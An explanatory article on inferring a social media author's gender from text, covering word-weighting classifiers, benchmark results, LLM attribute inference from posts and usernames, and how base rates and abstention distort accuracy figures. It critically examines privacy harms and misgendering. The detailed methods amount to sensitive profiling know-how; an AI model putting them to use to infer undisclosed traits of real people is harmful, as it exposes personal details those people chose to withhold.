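# Inferring an author's gender from social media text: uses in advertising and moderation, and the harm to privacy

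## What does it mean to infer an author's gender from text?

Gender inference is guessing a person's gender from data in which they have not stated it. Inferring gender from someone's writing is a form of author profiling, which means estimating a writer's traits, such as age or gender, from what they write. Software does this to social media posts with a classifier, a program that assigns each input one label from a fixed set. For gender, the labels are nearly always just male and female. The label assigned to a person is their inferred gender.

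Take an invented post from an account under the name Casey:

> third night up with the baby and my husband slept through ALL of it. ughhh

If the post is sincere, a reader learns that Casey has a husband and gets up at night for a baby, but not what Casey's gender is. Most people with husbands are women, so Casey is more likely to be a woman, and the wording also suggests this. In *Gender identity and lexical variation in social media*, Bamman, Eisenstein and Schnoebelen (2012) studied 14,464 Twitter users in the United States and found that "husband", "ugh" and stretched-out spellings were all more typical of the accounts they had labelled female. But a man married to a man could also have written the post, as could a non-binary person (someone whose gender is not simply man or woman).

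Guesses about an author's gender from text can be wrong. Nguyen, Trieschnigg and colleagues (2014), in *Why Gender and Age Prediction from Tweets is Hard*, ran an online game in which players guessed the sex of Dutch Twitter users from 20 to 40 of their tweets alone. One account, written by a 16-year-old boy, was full of hearts and endearments, and 77% of the 181 players who saw it guessed female. He mostly talked with female friends on Twitter, and the researchers suggest that he may have adapted his style to theirs.

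### Sex, gender and declared gender

The word "gender" covers several things that can differ in the same person. Sex usually means the category, male or female and in some cases intersex, that a person is assigned at birth on medical grounds. Fosch-Villaronga, Poulsen and colleagues (2021), in *A little bird told me your gender*, add that sex can change through medical transition. Gender identity is a person's inner sense of their gender. Gender expression is how someone presents gender to other people through clothes, manner and writing. Declared gender is what a person states, for example in a sign-up form or a survey. It usually matches their gender identity, though people also leave the box blank, pick the closer of two options that don't fit, or lie.

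Many researchers hold that each person is the ultimate authority on their own gender identity. *Toward Gender-Inclusive Coreference Resolution* (2019), a paper on how software links pronouns to people, calls this view gender self-determination. On this view, a program can at best predict how someone would describe their gender if asked.

Of all these, writing displays only expression, and the reader supplies part of the impression. In *A Cracked Mirror*, Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri (2026) had 1,060 US adults chat for three minutes at a time with a large language model (LLM). An LLM is trained on very large amounts of text and can read posts and answer questions about them. The participants knew from the start that their partner was a machine, but they still rated its gender from 0 (very masculine) to 6 (very feminine). When the model was instructed to be neither masculine nor feminine, the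 average rating was 2.73, slightly to the masculine side of the midpoint. One participant gave a "very feminine" partner a slightly masculine rating because it knew about mixed martial arts. No man or woman wrote any of these texts, so the ratings can only reflect wording, subject matter and what the participants expected of men and women.

The meaning of a system's gender label depends on its reference label, the gender that researchers treat as correct when they train or test the classifier. Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues say that automated systems usually start from sex, but the people who build text classifiers have seldom had medical or birth records. Nguyen and colleagues call their reference label "biological sex", but annotators assigned it after reading each user's tweets, Twitter profile and pages on sites such as Facebook and LinkedIn. *Gender Inference using Statistical Name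 Characteristics in Twitter* (2016) relies on an older dataset in which three paid online workers looked at each profile picture. An account got a label only if all three agreed, and 12,681 of 50,000 accounts got one. Both datasets therefore record perceived gender, the gender that strangers inferred. The annotators of *Arap-Tweet* (2018), a collection of Arabic tweets, replaced users whose gender they could not determine, which removed the hardest cases before anyone measured accuracy.

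Flekova, Carpenter and colleagues (2016), in *Analyzing Biases in Human Perception of User Age and Gender from Text*, instead used declared gender, taken from other public profiles that people had linked to their Twitter accounts. They trained one classifier on declared gender and another on the majority guess of nine readers, then tested both against declared gender. The difference in accuracy was small, with the first classifier right for 85.3% of users and the second for 83.4%. But men mistaken for women made up 6.9% of all users with the first classifier and 9.9% with the second, because the second had learned the readers' tendency to make that mistake.

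The usual label is either the gender an author declares or a stranger's impression of it, recorded as male or female. Few researchers include anyone outside those two categories. *Much Ado About Gender* (2023), a review of research on information access, found that most papers let people identify their own gender, but none successfully accounted for non-binary people.

### Statements, names and style

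People use "gender inference" for three operations that have little in common, so an accuracy figure means little unless the reader knows which one it measures.

The simplest method is to read what the author states. If Casey writes "as a mother", a program that picks out the phrase is recording a declared gender, which strictly speaking is not inference. The method still fails when the program misreads who the words are about. *Beyond Social Media Analytics* (2020), which describes a system for extracting such details from online posts, warns that advice posts often contain gender cues about the person receiving the advice. For example, a man can write "as a pregnant woman you should ask your doctor first".

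A post can hint at its author's gender without stating it. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) used an automatic filter to keep only social media posts with no explicit demographic label. Three annotators read all 160 candidate posts, and a majority judged that gender could be inferred from 22 of the 120 that passed the filter. This figure counts posts where annotators thought they could tell the author's gender, which is weaker evidence than a count of correct guesses.

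Gender can be guessed from a user's name without using their posts. Bamman and colleagues assigned each user the majority gender for their first name, using the US Social Security Administration's counts of given names. This works well for names in the records, and the median user in their data had a name that belongs to one gender 99.6% of the time. Coverage is a weakness, however. *Confounds and Consequences in Geotagged Twitter Data* (2015) matched Twitter profiles to the same agency's records and had to leave out 33% of accounts. The method doesn't work for pseudonyms and is unreliable for names like Casey that are common among both men and women.

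Most people take inferring gender from text to mean guessing from style and topic, which is the main subject here. Bamman and colleagues trained a classifier on the 10,000 most common words and word-like items in their collection of tweets, such as emoticons and punctuation. For 88% of users, it matched a gender label based on their first names. Nobody asked the users their gender, so the 88% is the rate at which a guess from words agreed with a guess from a name. Most of the names were used overwhelmingly by one gender, so the rate of agreement with users' actual gender would probably be similar for people who tweet under their real names. The researchers assumed that most users did, and for that reason they looked only at aggregate trends.

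Style (how someone writes) and topic (what they write about) are also hard to separate. Bamman and colleagues recount a 2006 study of blogs by Susan Herring and John Paolillo, who first found the familiar pattern of women using more pronouns and other "involved" language and men using more "informational" language. When they compared diaries only with diaries and link-collecting blogs only with link-collecting blogs, the differences disappeared. Women had written more of the diaries, so a classifier trained on all the blogs together would have predicted gender better than chance by detecting diaries.

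In a single short text, the topic can be almost the only clue to the author's gender. Bolzoni and Capraro (2026), in *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous*, gave ten current LLMs one childish sentence at a time, for instance about a doll called Molly or a Superman figure, and asked each model to imagine the writer's name, age and gender. They scored the answers from 0 (always the stereotyped gender) to 1 (always the opposite). On the stereotypically masculine sentences, Alibaba's Qwen3.6 scored 0, meaning it imagined a boy every time, while Mistral Small 4 scored 0.39. The sentences had no real authors, so no answer was correct, and imagining a writer is not quite the same task as identifying one. Still, the models were choosing a gender based on topic, and they differed in how often they followed the stereotype.

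### Why a platform would guess

Platforms can ask users their gender, but not everyone answers. *Demographic Prediction Based on User's Browsing Behavior* notes that advertisers want to target demographic groups, while internet users are reluctant to share demographic information. It makes its predictions from the web pages people visit, partly because only 8% of internet users wrote blogs at the time. Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues reported in 2021 that Twitter inferred gender from a wide variety of sources. A platform's inference may therefore not be based on posts alone, so its errors don't show how well gender can be inferred from text. They also point out that advertising tolerates classification errors well. A guess somewhat better than chance can be worth having when a mistake results in one badly aimed advertisement.

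Sometimes the author of a text can't be asked about themselves. PAN, which runs public competitions in text analysis, gave two examples in *Author Profiling 2016* (2016): a company that wants to learn from online reviews what sort of people dislike its products, and an investigator with a harassing message from an unknown sender.

### Counting right and wrong guesses

The table below illustrates the measures used in this field on a small group, by rounding one of Flekova and colleagues' results to 100 users. The classifier used only the words in 100 tweets from each user, and its guesses were checked against their declared gender.

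| | Labelled female | Labelled male | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared female | 41 | 10 | 51 |
| Declared male | 7 | 42 | 49 |
| Total | 48 | 52 | 100 |

Accuracy is the share of all guesses that match the reference label. Here it is 41 plus 42 out of 100, or 83%. Precision is the share of users given a label for whom it is correct. Of the 48 users labelled female, 41 had declared themselves female, so precision for that label is 85%. Recall is the share of a group's members whom the classifier labels correctly. It found 41 of the 51 female users, so recall for that group is 80%. The base rate is a group's share of all users, here 51% for female users.

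Precision depends on the base rate, which here is the share of women in the group. Suppose someone runs the same classifier on a forum with 10 women and 90 men, and its error rates stay the same. It labels 8 of the women and about 13 of the men female. Only 8 of the 21 people labeled female are women, so precision drops from 85% to 38%, while accuracy rises slightly to 85%.

### From authorship studies to social media

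Author profiling grew out of attempts to identify who wrote a text. At the end of the nineteenth century, the American physicist Thomas Mendenhall compared word lengths in Shakespeare, Bacon and Marlowe, and later scholars compared the frequencies of small common words. Researchers began using similar methods to infer gender around 2000. In *Refs on Gender variation in written text?*, a message to a linguists' mailing list, Argamon (2000) reported telling male from female authors with about 72% accuracy from pronouns, prepositions and similar words, and asked whether anyone else was working on the problem. In *Automatically Categorizing Written Texts by Author Gender*, Koppel, Argamon and Shimoni (2002) reached about 80% accuracy on 566 books and articles from the British National Corpus, with equal numbers of men and women in each genre. They used 405 function words (such as "the" and "with")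 and patterns of parts of speech, chosen to be more or less independent of topic.

In a follow-up, *Gender, Genre, and Writing Style in Formal Written Texts*, Argamon, Koppel and colleagues reported that women used more pronouns and men used more words such as "a", "the" and "that", while women and men referred to things about equally often overall. The researchers thought it was too early to offer a cognitive explanation for the difference.

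Those results do not carry over to a post like Casey's. The documents in the 2002 study averaged about 34,000 words, whereas the tweets researchers studied a decade later had at most 140 characters. Koppel and colleagues' program also did barely better than chance when they trained it on fiction and tested it on non-fiction, or the reverse.

Blogs gave researchers shorter and more personal texts, in far greater numbers. In *Mining the Blogosphere*, Argamon, Koppel and colleagues analysed over 140 million words and found that both style and topic varied with gender and age. Bamman and colleagues report that this work was 80.5% accurate across 19,320 blogs. Researchers turned to Twitter from about 2010. One early team found users to study through their links to sororities, fraternities and hygiene products. Bamman and colleagues object that this method favours people with very particular kinds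 of gendered identity. *Hidden Signals in Language* (2026) reports that even simple classifiers can infer gender and age from Reddit comments, and do so more readily than personality.

All of these studies measure whether the guess is right. Improving the classifier would not settle whether anyone should make the guess and then keep it. Even a correct label could attach to Casey's account a gender that Casey had chosen to leave out. If the label is wrong, it could misgender Casey, or treat them as a gender that is not theirs, and still cost the advertiser almost nothing.

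## How does a program guess gender from posts?

For about twenty years, a program that guessed gender from writing first had to learn from examples. Researchers gave it texts by people whose gender they had already recorded, and it calculated which words each group used more. With an LLM, anyone can skip that step by pasting a user's posts into a chatbot and asking whether a man or a woman wrote them. Researchers still use the older method, which is easier to follow because a reader can do all the arithmetic by hand.

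### Counting and weighing words

The work starts with posts and reference labels. The classifier learns whatever the labels record, errors included.

The program then breaks each user's posts into features, which can be words, pairs of neighbouring words or short runs of characters. A program that compares only whole words treats "ugh", "ughh" and "ughhhh" as unrelated, but one that uses character runs can detect the "ugh" in all three. Character runs also pick up emoticons, and they work in languages such as Chinese that put no spaces between words. For each user, the program records which features occur, or how often, and ignores the rest of the text.

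Every feature has a weight. In this example, a positive weight points towards a woman and a negative weight towards a man. To classify a user, the program adds up the weights of the features it found. Suppose that it has weights for three features of Casey's post about the baby and the sleeping husband:

| Feature in Casey's post | Invented weight |
|---|---|
| "husband" | +0.8 |
| "ugh" | +0.5 |
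| "third" | −0.4 |
| Sum (s) | +0.9 |

The sum could be any number, so the program converts it into a probability p between 0 and 1 with the logistic formula:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−s)

Here e is a constant, about 2.718. A sum of 0 gives a probability of exactly 0.5, a large positive sum gives one close to 1, and a large negative sum gives one close to 0. For Casey, e^−0.9 is about 0.41, so p is 1 divided by 1.41, an estimated 71% chance that Casey is a woman. If the program labels everyone above 50% as female, Casey gets that label. If it requires a probability of at least 90% for either gender, it gives Casey no label, which is called abstention.

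Adding a weight multiplies the odds that the author is a woman. Starting from even odds, "husband" multiplies them by 2.2, "ugh" by about 1.6, and "third" by 0.67, giving odds of about 2.5 to 1, or the same 71%. Because the program only adds weights, a feature counts the same regardless of the surrounding text. "Husband" contributes 0.8 whether Casey is complaining about their own husband or a sister's.

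A real classifier also adds a constant that reflects the share of women among the users it learned from. The example leaves it out, which assumes that half of those users were women. For the invented forum with 10 women and 90 men, the right constant would be about −2.2. Casey's sum would drop to −1.3 and the probability that Casey is a woman to 21%, so the classifier would label the same post male.

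The program learns its weights by correcting its errors on labelled users, without using the meaning of any word. All the weights start at zero. For each user, the program calculates p and compares it with the label, counting female as 1 and male as 0. Suppose Casey's label is female. The program's 0.71 was too low by 0.29, so it raises each of the three weights by a small part of that error, say a tenth. The same post would now score about 0.73. If the label had been male, the program's answer would have been too high by 0.71, and it would have lowered all three weights. After many passes through thousands of users, words that men and women use equally have weights near zero.

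The last step is to test the classifier on users left out of its training data, because a program with millions of features can partly memorise the users in that data.

*A Computational Framework for Interpretable Text-Based Personality Assessment from Social Media* (2025) describes one such recent classifier. The classifier gives each word sequence in a user's comments a score, which is higher if the user writes it often and other users rarely do. It then compresses the scores into 500 numbers per user and applies the logistic formula to them. Each weight applies to a group of words that tend to occur together, so it is harder to tell which word produced a guess. Its guesses matched the known gender of 89.3% of 3,084 Reddit users.

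### The Twitter study of 2011

Burger, Henderson and colleagues (2011), in *Discriminating Gender on Twitter*, applied word counting to far more users than earlier Twitter studies had. Twitter profiles had no field for gender, but many users linked to personal blogs on sites whose profile pages had a drop-down menu for it. The researchers followed the links automatically and copied the answers back to the Twitter accounts, which gave them about 184,000 users with a declared gender, 55% of them female.

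The researchers then checked whether people had answered honestly. Of 1,000 users, 136 had both a gender listed on their blog and an obvious clue in their Twitter description, such as being a mother of three. The two agreed every time. The researchers admit that some people may be misrepresenting themselves the same way in both places.

Another 53,817 of the linked users had left the gender field blank, so Burger and colleagues could neither train nor test on them. This gap in the data matters more for how platforms use these guesses, because these are the people whose gender a platform would have to infer. They posted fewer tweets on average, and they may not write like the people who filled in the field.

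The classifier used single words, word pairs and runs of up to five characters, taken from the tweets and from three parts of the profile. It recorded only whether each of these 15.6 million distinct features occurred. About a third of the users wrote mainly in languages other than English, and the program treated every language the same way. It learned how much weight to give each feature using Winnow, a method that adds up the weights and adjusts them by multiplying them up or down. In a first trial on single words, Winnow reached 74.0% accuracy in under seven minutes, while a popular alternative reached 71.8% and took over fifteen hours.

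The table gives accuracy on 18,380 users whom the researchers had kept out of the training data.

| What the classifier saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing (everyone labelled female) | 54.9% |
| One tweet | 67.8% |
| Profile description | 71.2% |
| All collected tweets, 22 per user on average | 75.5% |
| Screen name, such as jsmith92 | 77.1% |
| Tweets and screen name | 81.4% |
| Tweets, screen name and description | 84.3% |
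| Full name, such as John Smith | 89.1% |
| All four | 92.0% |

The team tested the classifier on a second group of users, held back until the end. It guessed gender correctly 66.5% of the time from one tweet, 74.5% from all of a user's tweets and 91.8% from all the available data on the user.

Most of the 92% accuracy comes from reading names. The full name alone gave 89.1%, and everything else the user had written added about three points. Guessing from a single tweet was only 13 points more accurate than calling everyone female. Accuracy rose with the number of tweets per user and was still rising when the researchers ran out of users to train on, so 75.5% was not the upper limit for text.

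Names work so well as clues to gender, even unusual ones, because a program that has seen many names can learn typical beginnings and endings from runs of characters. *Gender Inference using Statistical Name Characteristics in Twitter* reports that most female names end in a vowel and most male names in a consonant, a rule that holds for about 60% of North American names and 80% of German ones. The paper's logistic classifier, based on traits like the number of vowels and syllables, got about 71% of the names in a large international dictionary right. Such a classifier can guess gender from a name that is on no list.

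Burger and colleagues also recruited 794 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, to guess each user's gender from all of that user's tweets, without a name or profile. Five workers judged each user. Individual answers were right 60.4% of the time, and the majority answer was right 65.7% of the time. The classifier scored 75.5% on the same users. Of the 130 workers who judged at least 100 users each, fewer than 5% beat it.

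This comparison is somewhat unfair to the humans. The workers judged all 18,380 users, including those who did not write in English, and each worker could probably read only a few of the languages. Some may also have rushed. The average worker got 68.7% right, but the average among those who judged 100 or more users was 62.2%. Still, the result shows that, across thousands of people, a program can pick up weak patterns that a casual reader misses.

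### Which words carry the signal

Burger and colleagues ranked their features by how informative each one was about gender. The exclamation mark, "love", "my", "so", "haha" and the smiley ranked near the top. Most of these are weak clues. About 60% of users who wrote an exclamation mark were women, compared with 55% of all users. The figure was 70% for the smiley, 83% for "cute" and 86% for a typed heart. The classifier adds up hundreds of such clues.

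Only five of the 1,000 strongest features were associated with men. These included fragments of the word "Google", though 32% of the people who used them were women. A classifier like this therefore labels a user male mostly because female-typical features are missing, so it has little evidence that a woman who writes plainly, without hearts or laughter, is female.

The features are also of different kinds. Exclamation marks, laughter and stretched words are matters of style, "hair" and "Google" are topics, and "husband" relates to the writer's relationships. One of the male features, "http", reflected a typing habit. On a quick inspection, the researchers found that women were more likely to leave off the "http://" when they typed a web address, which made it look as though men posted more links.

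Relationship words deserve special caution. A program may treat "husband" as a sign that the author is a woman. A man with a husband will keep mentioning him, so reading more of his posts only adds evidence for the wrong answer. A longer sample does give a fairer picture of habits such as using exclamation marks.

Some programs group words by subject instead of weighing each one. Ludu (2014), in *Inferring gender of a Twitter user using celebrities it follows*, used a dictionary that sorts words into categories such as family, money and swearing. Based on earlier research, he expected women to use more pronouns, emotion words, kinship terms and abbreviations like "lol", and men to use more numbers, technology words and swearing. With up to 1,000 tweets per user, the word categories gave 80.4% accuracy. Adding habits such as how often someone tweeted raised it to 82.3%, and adding the celebrities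 each user followed, which is not information from the text, raised it to 85.7%. The study had only 265 users, labelled by first name, so one percentage point is fewer than three people.

The lists of typical words sometimes differ between studies. *Gender and Variation in Social Media* (2012) summarises an early Twitter study by Delip Rao and others, who found that women used more emoticons, ellipses, stretched words and sounds like "ah" and "hmm". The only words strongly tied to men were "yeah" and "yea". Ludu, in contrast, lists words of agreement as typical of women. The lists may differ because the studies sampled different people. Rao's team found its users partly through sororities and fraternities, while Ludu's users had common American first names.

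Transcribed speech gives some indication of how well programs can guess gender without typing habits. In *SPARC*, Tsaprazlis, Yi and colleagues (2026) used podcast transcripts, which contain no emoticons or stretched spellings, to test whether programs could tell if two speakers were of the same sex. They had no declared gender for the speakers, so they used labels that other software had inferred from the voices. Given about 200 words from one speaker and a sample from another, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini had an error rate of 37.7%, compared with 50% for chance. The older text-comparison programs were close to chance.

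Comparing two speakers is harder than labelling one, since a mistake about either speaker makes the answer wrong. GPT-5-mini's result is therefore better than it looks, as two independent guesses that are each right 75% of the time would produce roughly the same error rate. Its error rate rose to 43.7% when both speakers came from the same episode, and so were probably discussing the same things, which suggests that some of the signal came from topic.

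### Asking an LLM

An LLM learns by predicting the next piece of text, and in doing so picks up associations between words, jobs, hobbies and the people who tend to mention them. To guess an author's gender, someone puts the author's posts and a question into the prompt, the text that the model responds to. They don't have to collect users labelled by gender first, and one prompt can also cover age, income and location.

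*Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) includes an example prompt that presents the task as a guessing game, supplies a Reddit comment about a canoe trip, and asks for step-by-step reasoning followed by three guesses. The commenter mentions "my buddies", describes the group as "city boys" from Montreal, and is now treasurer of the local canoe club. "City boys" comes close to a statement of gender, but the model's explanation also counted the job of treasurer as evidence because people often see it as a man's role. The explanation doesn't show how much each clue contributed, and the reasons a model gives may not be what produced its answer.

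Unlike word counting, LLMs can take context into account, so that a sister's husband need not count as the writer's own. They can also use facts about the world. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a commenter who had to do "RS" in Switzerland before starting university. RS is the army's recruit school, which is compulsory only for men. A word-counting classifier could use that clue only if enough of the users it learned from had mentioned RS.

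The same associations can produce an answer even when the text contains almost no evidence. *DAIQ* (2025) tested whether models would assign demographic traits to people based on a question they had asked. Some models did, and the rate stayed stable when the researchers repeated the test or changed how much randomness they allowed in the answers. The researchers concluded that the answers came from the models' prior assumptions, not random noise.

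### What the 97.8% measures

The best-known test of LLMs on this task is also by Staab and colleagues. They sampled 520 Reddit profiles with 5,814 comments written between 2012 and early 2016. The comments came from 381 subreddits (Reddit's topic forums) where they expected people to reveal personal details. They tested whether a model could infer each person's age, education, sex, occupation, relationship status, location, place of birth and income.

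The researchers made the labels by reading each Reddit user's profile and writing down what they could tell, without asking the users. This took about 112 hours. They scored each label from 1 to 5 for how certain they were and how hard it had been. They could see which subreddit a comment came from and could search the web in the hardest cases, while the models saw only the comments.

GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, did best of the nine models tested. It matched 85.5% of all the labels and 97.8% of those for sex. To check whether the models had memorised the comments, Staab and colleagues gave most of the models the opening of long comments to complete. They found almost no word-for-word matches apart from things like well-known jokes and web addresses.

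The 97.8% score applies only to people whose gender the researchers could judge. They assigned a sex to 311 of the 520 profiles, then dropped the 32 labels they were least certain of. The score therefore excludes 241 profiles, nearly half. Most of the 279 that remained were also easy cases, with 226 in the two lowest grades of difficulty.

GPT-4 was right about roughly 273 of the 279. But a platform that wants a label for every account can't leave out difficult cases like the other 241. If GPT-4 had been forced to guess those and had done no better than chance, its accuracy over all 520 would have been about 76%. The true figure could well be higher, because a model may pick up clues that people miss.

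Another weakness is that the labels record perceived gender, so if the researchers and GPT-4 both took a woman for a man, the guess counted as correct. The 97.8% measures how often the model agreed with careful human readers of the same comments.

Staab and colleagues ran another test that avoids the first problem. They gave GPT-4 100 tweets from each of 1,900 English-language Twitter users in PAN's 2018 competition. Every user already had a gender label, and the researchers did not filter users by how easy they were to judge. GPT-4 correctly identified the gender of 1,715 users, or 90%, from the tweets alone. This result is a better guide than the earlier one to what GPT-4 could do with an ordinary user's tweets. The best system trained for the competition had reached 82%, though on different users.

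### Newer tests on posts

Khan, He and colleagues (2026), in *GraphProfiler*, tested LLMs on 208 Reddit users who had written 93,591 comments in total. The gender labels came from flair, a short tag that users can display next to their name, so they record declared gender. However, *Unfair Mistakes on Social Media* (2025) points out that some people use a word for their gender that others use for their sex. Khan and colleagues removed comments they had flagged as directly stating the writer's age or sex, so the models had to rely mostly on indirect clues.

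Khan and colleagues used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. With Staab and colleagues' method, which puts a user's whole history into one prompt, it correctly identified the sex of 93.8% of users. The method failed completely for seven people whose histories were too long for the model. Khan and colleagues' own system first turns each post into a small map of facts about the writer, then queries the map. It was less accurate, at 88.5%, but it handled everyone and could identify the comments behind each guess.

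For sex, the system typically cited about 3% of a person's comments. Deleting those comments reduced accuracy more than deleting the same number at random, but accuracy did not collapse, because long histories contained other clues to the same attribute.

The logistic classifier described earlier scored 89.3% on users from the same collection of Reddit comments, PANDORA. The two tests used different selections of people, and with only 208 users the LLM's figure could easily be off by three points either way. So an LLM seems to beat a well-trained word counter on long histories, but perhaps not by much. Its main advantage is that it doesn't have to be trained for this task.

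Gender is much harder to infer from short texts. *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2026) tested whether three models could infer demographic traits from single posts by 1,000 users of X (formerly Twitter) who had described themselves in a survey. Claude Sonnet 4.5 looked accurate mostly because it named the most common category. GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash refused to make most of the guesses. The paper reports these results for nine traits together, so the result for gender alone may be better or worse.

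Gender is also hard to infer from formal language. *Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) covers speeches in the European Parliament, which rarely mention the speaker's own life and contain no symbols such as hearts. In one set of results, 71% of the women were labeled male, while 18% of the men were labeled female. GPT-4o was more balanced than the open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. If a model treats male as the default, it will usually label a speech without personal clues as a man's.

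### Starting from a username

In all of these LLM tests, the researchers chose what the model read. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2025), in *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics*, instead gave the models only an X username and let them look up the user online. The models could find posts, replies, profile descriptions and profile pictures, so their guesses were not based on text alone.

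The main test used 1,384 people who had taken part in a 2018 survey, stated their gender and shared their Twitter accounts. With the best wording of the question, OpenAI's o3 was right for 79% of them and GPT-4o for 78%. When the researchers asked o3 directly what it thought the user's gender was, accuracy fell to 59%. GPT-4o scored 60% with its worst combination of wording and account link. About 55% of the original survey sample were women, so the worst results were hardly better than calling everyone female.

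Alizadeh and colleagues also created 48 fake accounts to find out which signals the models used. GPT-4o wrote the posts for each account based on a persona's age, gender, class and politics. Both OpenAI models then guessed gender with 93% accuracy, well above their score on real people. This result is less impressive than it sounds because the posts were one model's imitation of how men and women write, and a few gave the answer away, such as one about being called "Grandma".

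X suspended 21 of the 48 accounts, leaving only their names and pictures visible. The models still guessed gender about as well for these accounts as for the others, so the researchers concluded that the models relied mainly on first and last names.

The evidence for this is thin. The suspended accounts still had pictures, and accuracy was higher for accounts with a picture than for those without. None of the differences was statistically significant, as expected with so few accounts. The test suggests that a name and a picture were enough for these accounts, but it can't separate the effects of the two or show what the models used for the 1,384 real people.

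Other evidence makes the conclusion plausible. The full name was already the best single clue in 2011, and LLMs are good at guessing gender from names, including non-English ones. *Gendered Cultural Discourse in Japan across the Prewar-Postwar Transition* (2025) reports that GPT-4o mini guessed gender from Japanese names alone with an average accuracy of 93.7% on four lists of 100 names each. When a model is given a name that clearly signals gender, the posts add little. For an account like Casey's, with an ambiguous name, the guess would depend much more on the text and the picture.

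All of these tests used older models, and even those published in autumn 2026 used models released in 2024 and 2025. Bolzoni and Capraro tested current models, but on sentences without real authors. Stronger models can probably infer gender from a long history of posts at least as well as GPT-4o did, but they won't do much better on a post that contains no clue.

A model can also treat men's and women's posts differently without labeling the author's gender. In their main experiment, Pagan and colleagues asked the three models to recommend 10 posts out of 100 using only the text. When the models were asked to pick controversial posts, men's share of the recommended posts was 11.5 percentage points higher than their share of the rest. Part of the difference came from the models' preference for particular content, such as news and social issues. Two of the three models had refused most requests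 to infer an author's traits, so a model's refusal to state someone's gender does not mean that gender has no effect on how it treats their posts.

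## How accurate is the guess for one person?

A good trained classifier, given 100 tweets from each person, guesses gender correctly for a little over four people in five. That figure is an average over a test group, often with equal numbers of women and men. The chance that the label on one account is right depends on who else is in the group, how much the person has written, what they write about and whether they write like most people of their gender.

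### Three years of competitions

From 2017 to 2019, the PAN competitions asked teams to guess the gender of Twitter users. The results show what trained classifiers could do before LLMs. The table gives the best score in each language from text alone. The scores come from PAN's *Author Profiling 2017* (2017), *Author Profiling 2018* (2018) and *Bots and Gender Profiling 2019* (2019). In 2018 and 2019, the programs had 100 tweets from each user.

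| Year | English | Spanish | Arabic | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 82.3% | 83.2% | 80.3% | 87.0% |
| 2018 | 82.2% | 82.0% | 81.7% | not tested |
| 2019 | 84.3% | 81.7% | not tested | not tested |

The 2018 competition also supplied ten images per user. One team's program guessed gender correctly for 79.7% of the English users from text, 81.6% from images and 85.8% from both, so it was slightly more accurate with ten images than with 100 tweets.

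The 2019 score measures something a little different. Half of the accounts that year were bots, which the programs also had to identify. *Overview of the 7th Author Profiling Task at PAN 2019* (Rangel and Rosso, 2019) lists 1,320 bots, 660 women and 660 men in the English test set. The gender score appears to count the bots too, because random guessing scored only 37%, while guessing between two genders would score about 50%.

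The best English entry separated bots from humans correctly for about 2,392 of the 2,640 accounts, and it chose the right label out of bot, man and woman for about 2,226. It therefore recognised about 166 people as human but assigned them the wrong gender. Its gender accuracy on the people it recognised was roughly between 84% and 87%, similar to the best scores of earlier years. It used logistic regression, the method applied earlier to Casey's post.

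Most entries did worse. The median English score in 2019 was 77%, and a simple program that used only 200 words scored 80%. GPT-4 later reached 90% on tweets from the 2018 competition, so the scores in the table are no longer the best.

*How well can machine learning predict demographics of social media users?* (Cesare, Grant and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 71 studies that inferred gender and found a similar average. Accuracy averaged 83% in the 53 studies that reported it, with a range from 65% to 99%. This average combines studies that used different signals. Those that used profile information, with or without posts, were more accurate than those that used posts alone. One reviewed study reached 71.4% accuracy using only the colours that users had chosen for their profiles.

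### The same classifier with fewer women

Suppose a forum has 700 men and 300 women, and a classifier is right for 80% of each gender. It labels 240 of the women female, but it also labels 140 of the men (20%) female. Of the 380 people labeled female, only 240, or 63%, are women, even though the classifier is 80% accurate overall.

Its male labels are much more reliable. It gives 620 people a male label, and 560 of them, or 90%, are men.

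Women make up 30% of the forum, so the odds that a random member is a woman are 3 to 7. The classifier labels 80% of women and 20% of men as female, so a woman is four times as likely as a man to get that label. A female label therefore raises the odds to 12 to 7, which means a member with that label has a 63% chance of being a woman. The label multiplies the odds by four on any forum where the classifier has these error rates, but the resulting chance also depends on the forum's share of women.

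| Women per 1,000 members | People labelled female | Women among them | Precision of the female label | Accuracy if everyone is labelled with the larger gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | 400 | 80% | 50% |
| 300 | 380 | 240 | 63% | 70% |
| 100 | 260 | 80 | 31% | 90% |

On the forum with 100 women, a program that labelled everyone male would be 90% accurate, ten percentage points better than the classifier, but would identify none of the women. Cesare and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers report measures such as precision and recall alongside accuracy when one group is larger than the other.

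A test group with equal numbers of women and men, like PAN's, makes it easy to compare programs, but a platform has to work with the base rate among its users. It may not know that rate for people who left the gender field blank, because the share of women among them could differ from the share among people who filled it in.

### Refusing to guess

A classifier can avoid some mistakes by labelling people only when its estimated probability is high. Suppose that, on the forum of 700 men and 300 women, the probability is high for half of each gender, and that the classifier is right about 96% of these people and 64% of the rest. Its overall accuracy is still 80%. The table shows what happens if it leaves the rest unlabelled.

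| | Labels everyone | Labels only when confident |
|---|---|---|
| Women labelled female | 240 | 144 |
| Men labelled female | 140 | 14 |
| Women labelled male | 60 | 6 |
| Men labelled male | 560 | 336 |
| No label | 0 | 500 |
| Precision of the female label | 63% | 91% |
| Recall for women | 80% | 48% |

The number of wrong labels falls from 200 to 20, but half the forum gets no label, and the classifier now finds fewer than half of the women. Its owner could advertise an accuracy of 96%, but that figure covers only the people it labelled. When a system can leave people unlabelled, its accuracy means little without the share of people it labelled.

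The people without a label are unlikely to be a random half. Bamman and colleagues compared their classifier's confidence about each Twitter user's gender with the gender of the people that user talked to. They counted two users as connected if each had mentioned the other, at least two weeks apart. Women's connections were 58% female on average, but 77% female for the tenth of women whose words the classifier rated most female and 40% for the tenth it rated least female. Men's connections were 67% male on average, but 78% male for the tenth of men rated most male and 49% for the tenth rated least male.

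A high threshold would therefore tend to favour people who talk mostly to their own gender. The link is moderate, with correlations of 0.38 for women and 0.33 for men (1 would be a perfect match and 0 no link), so there are many exceptions. The cause is also unclear, as people may adapt their style to their friends or find friends who share their interests.

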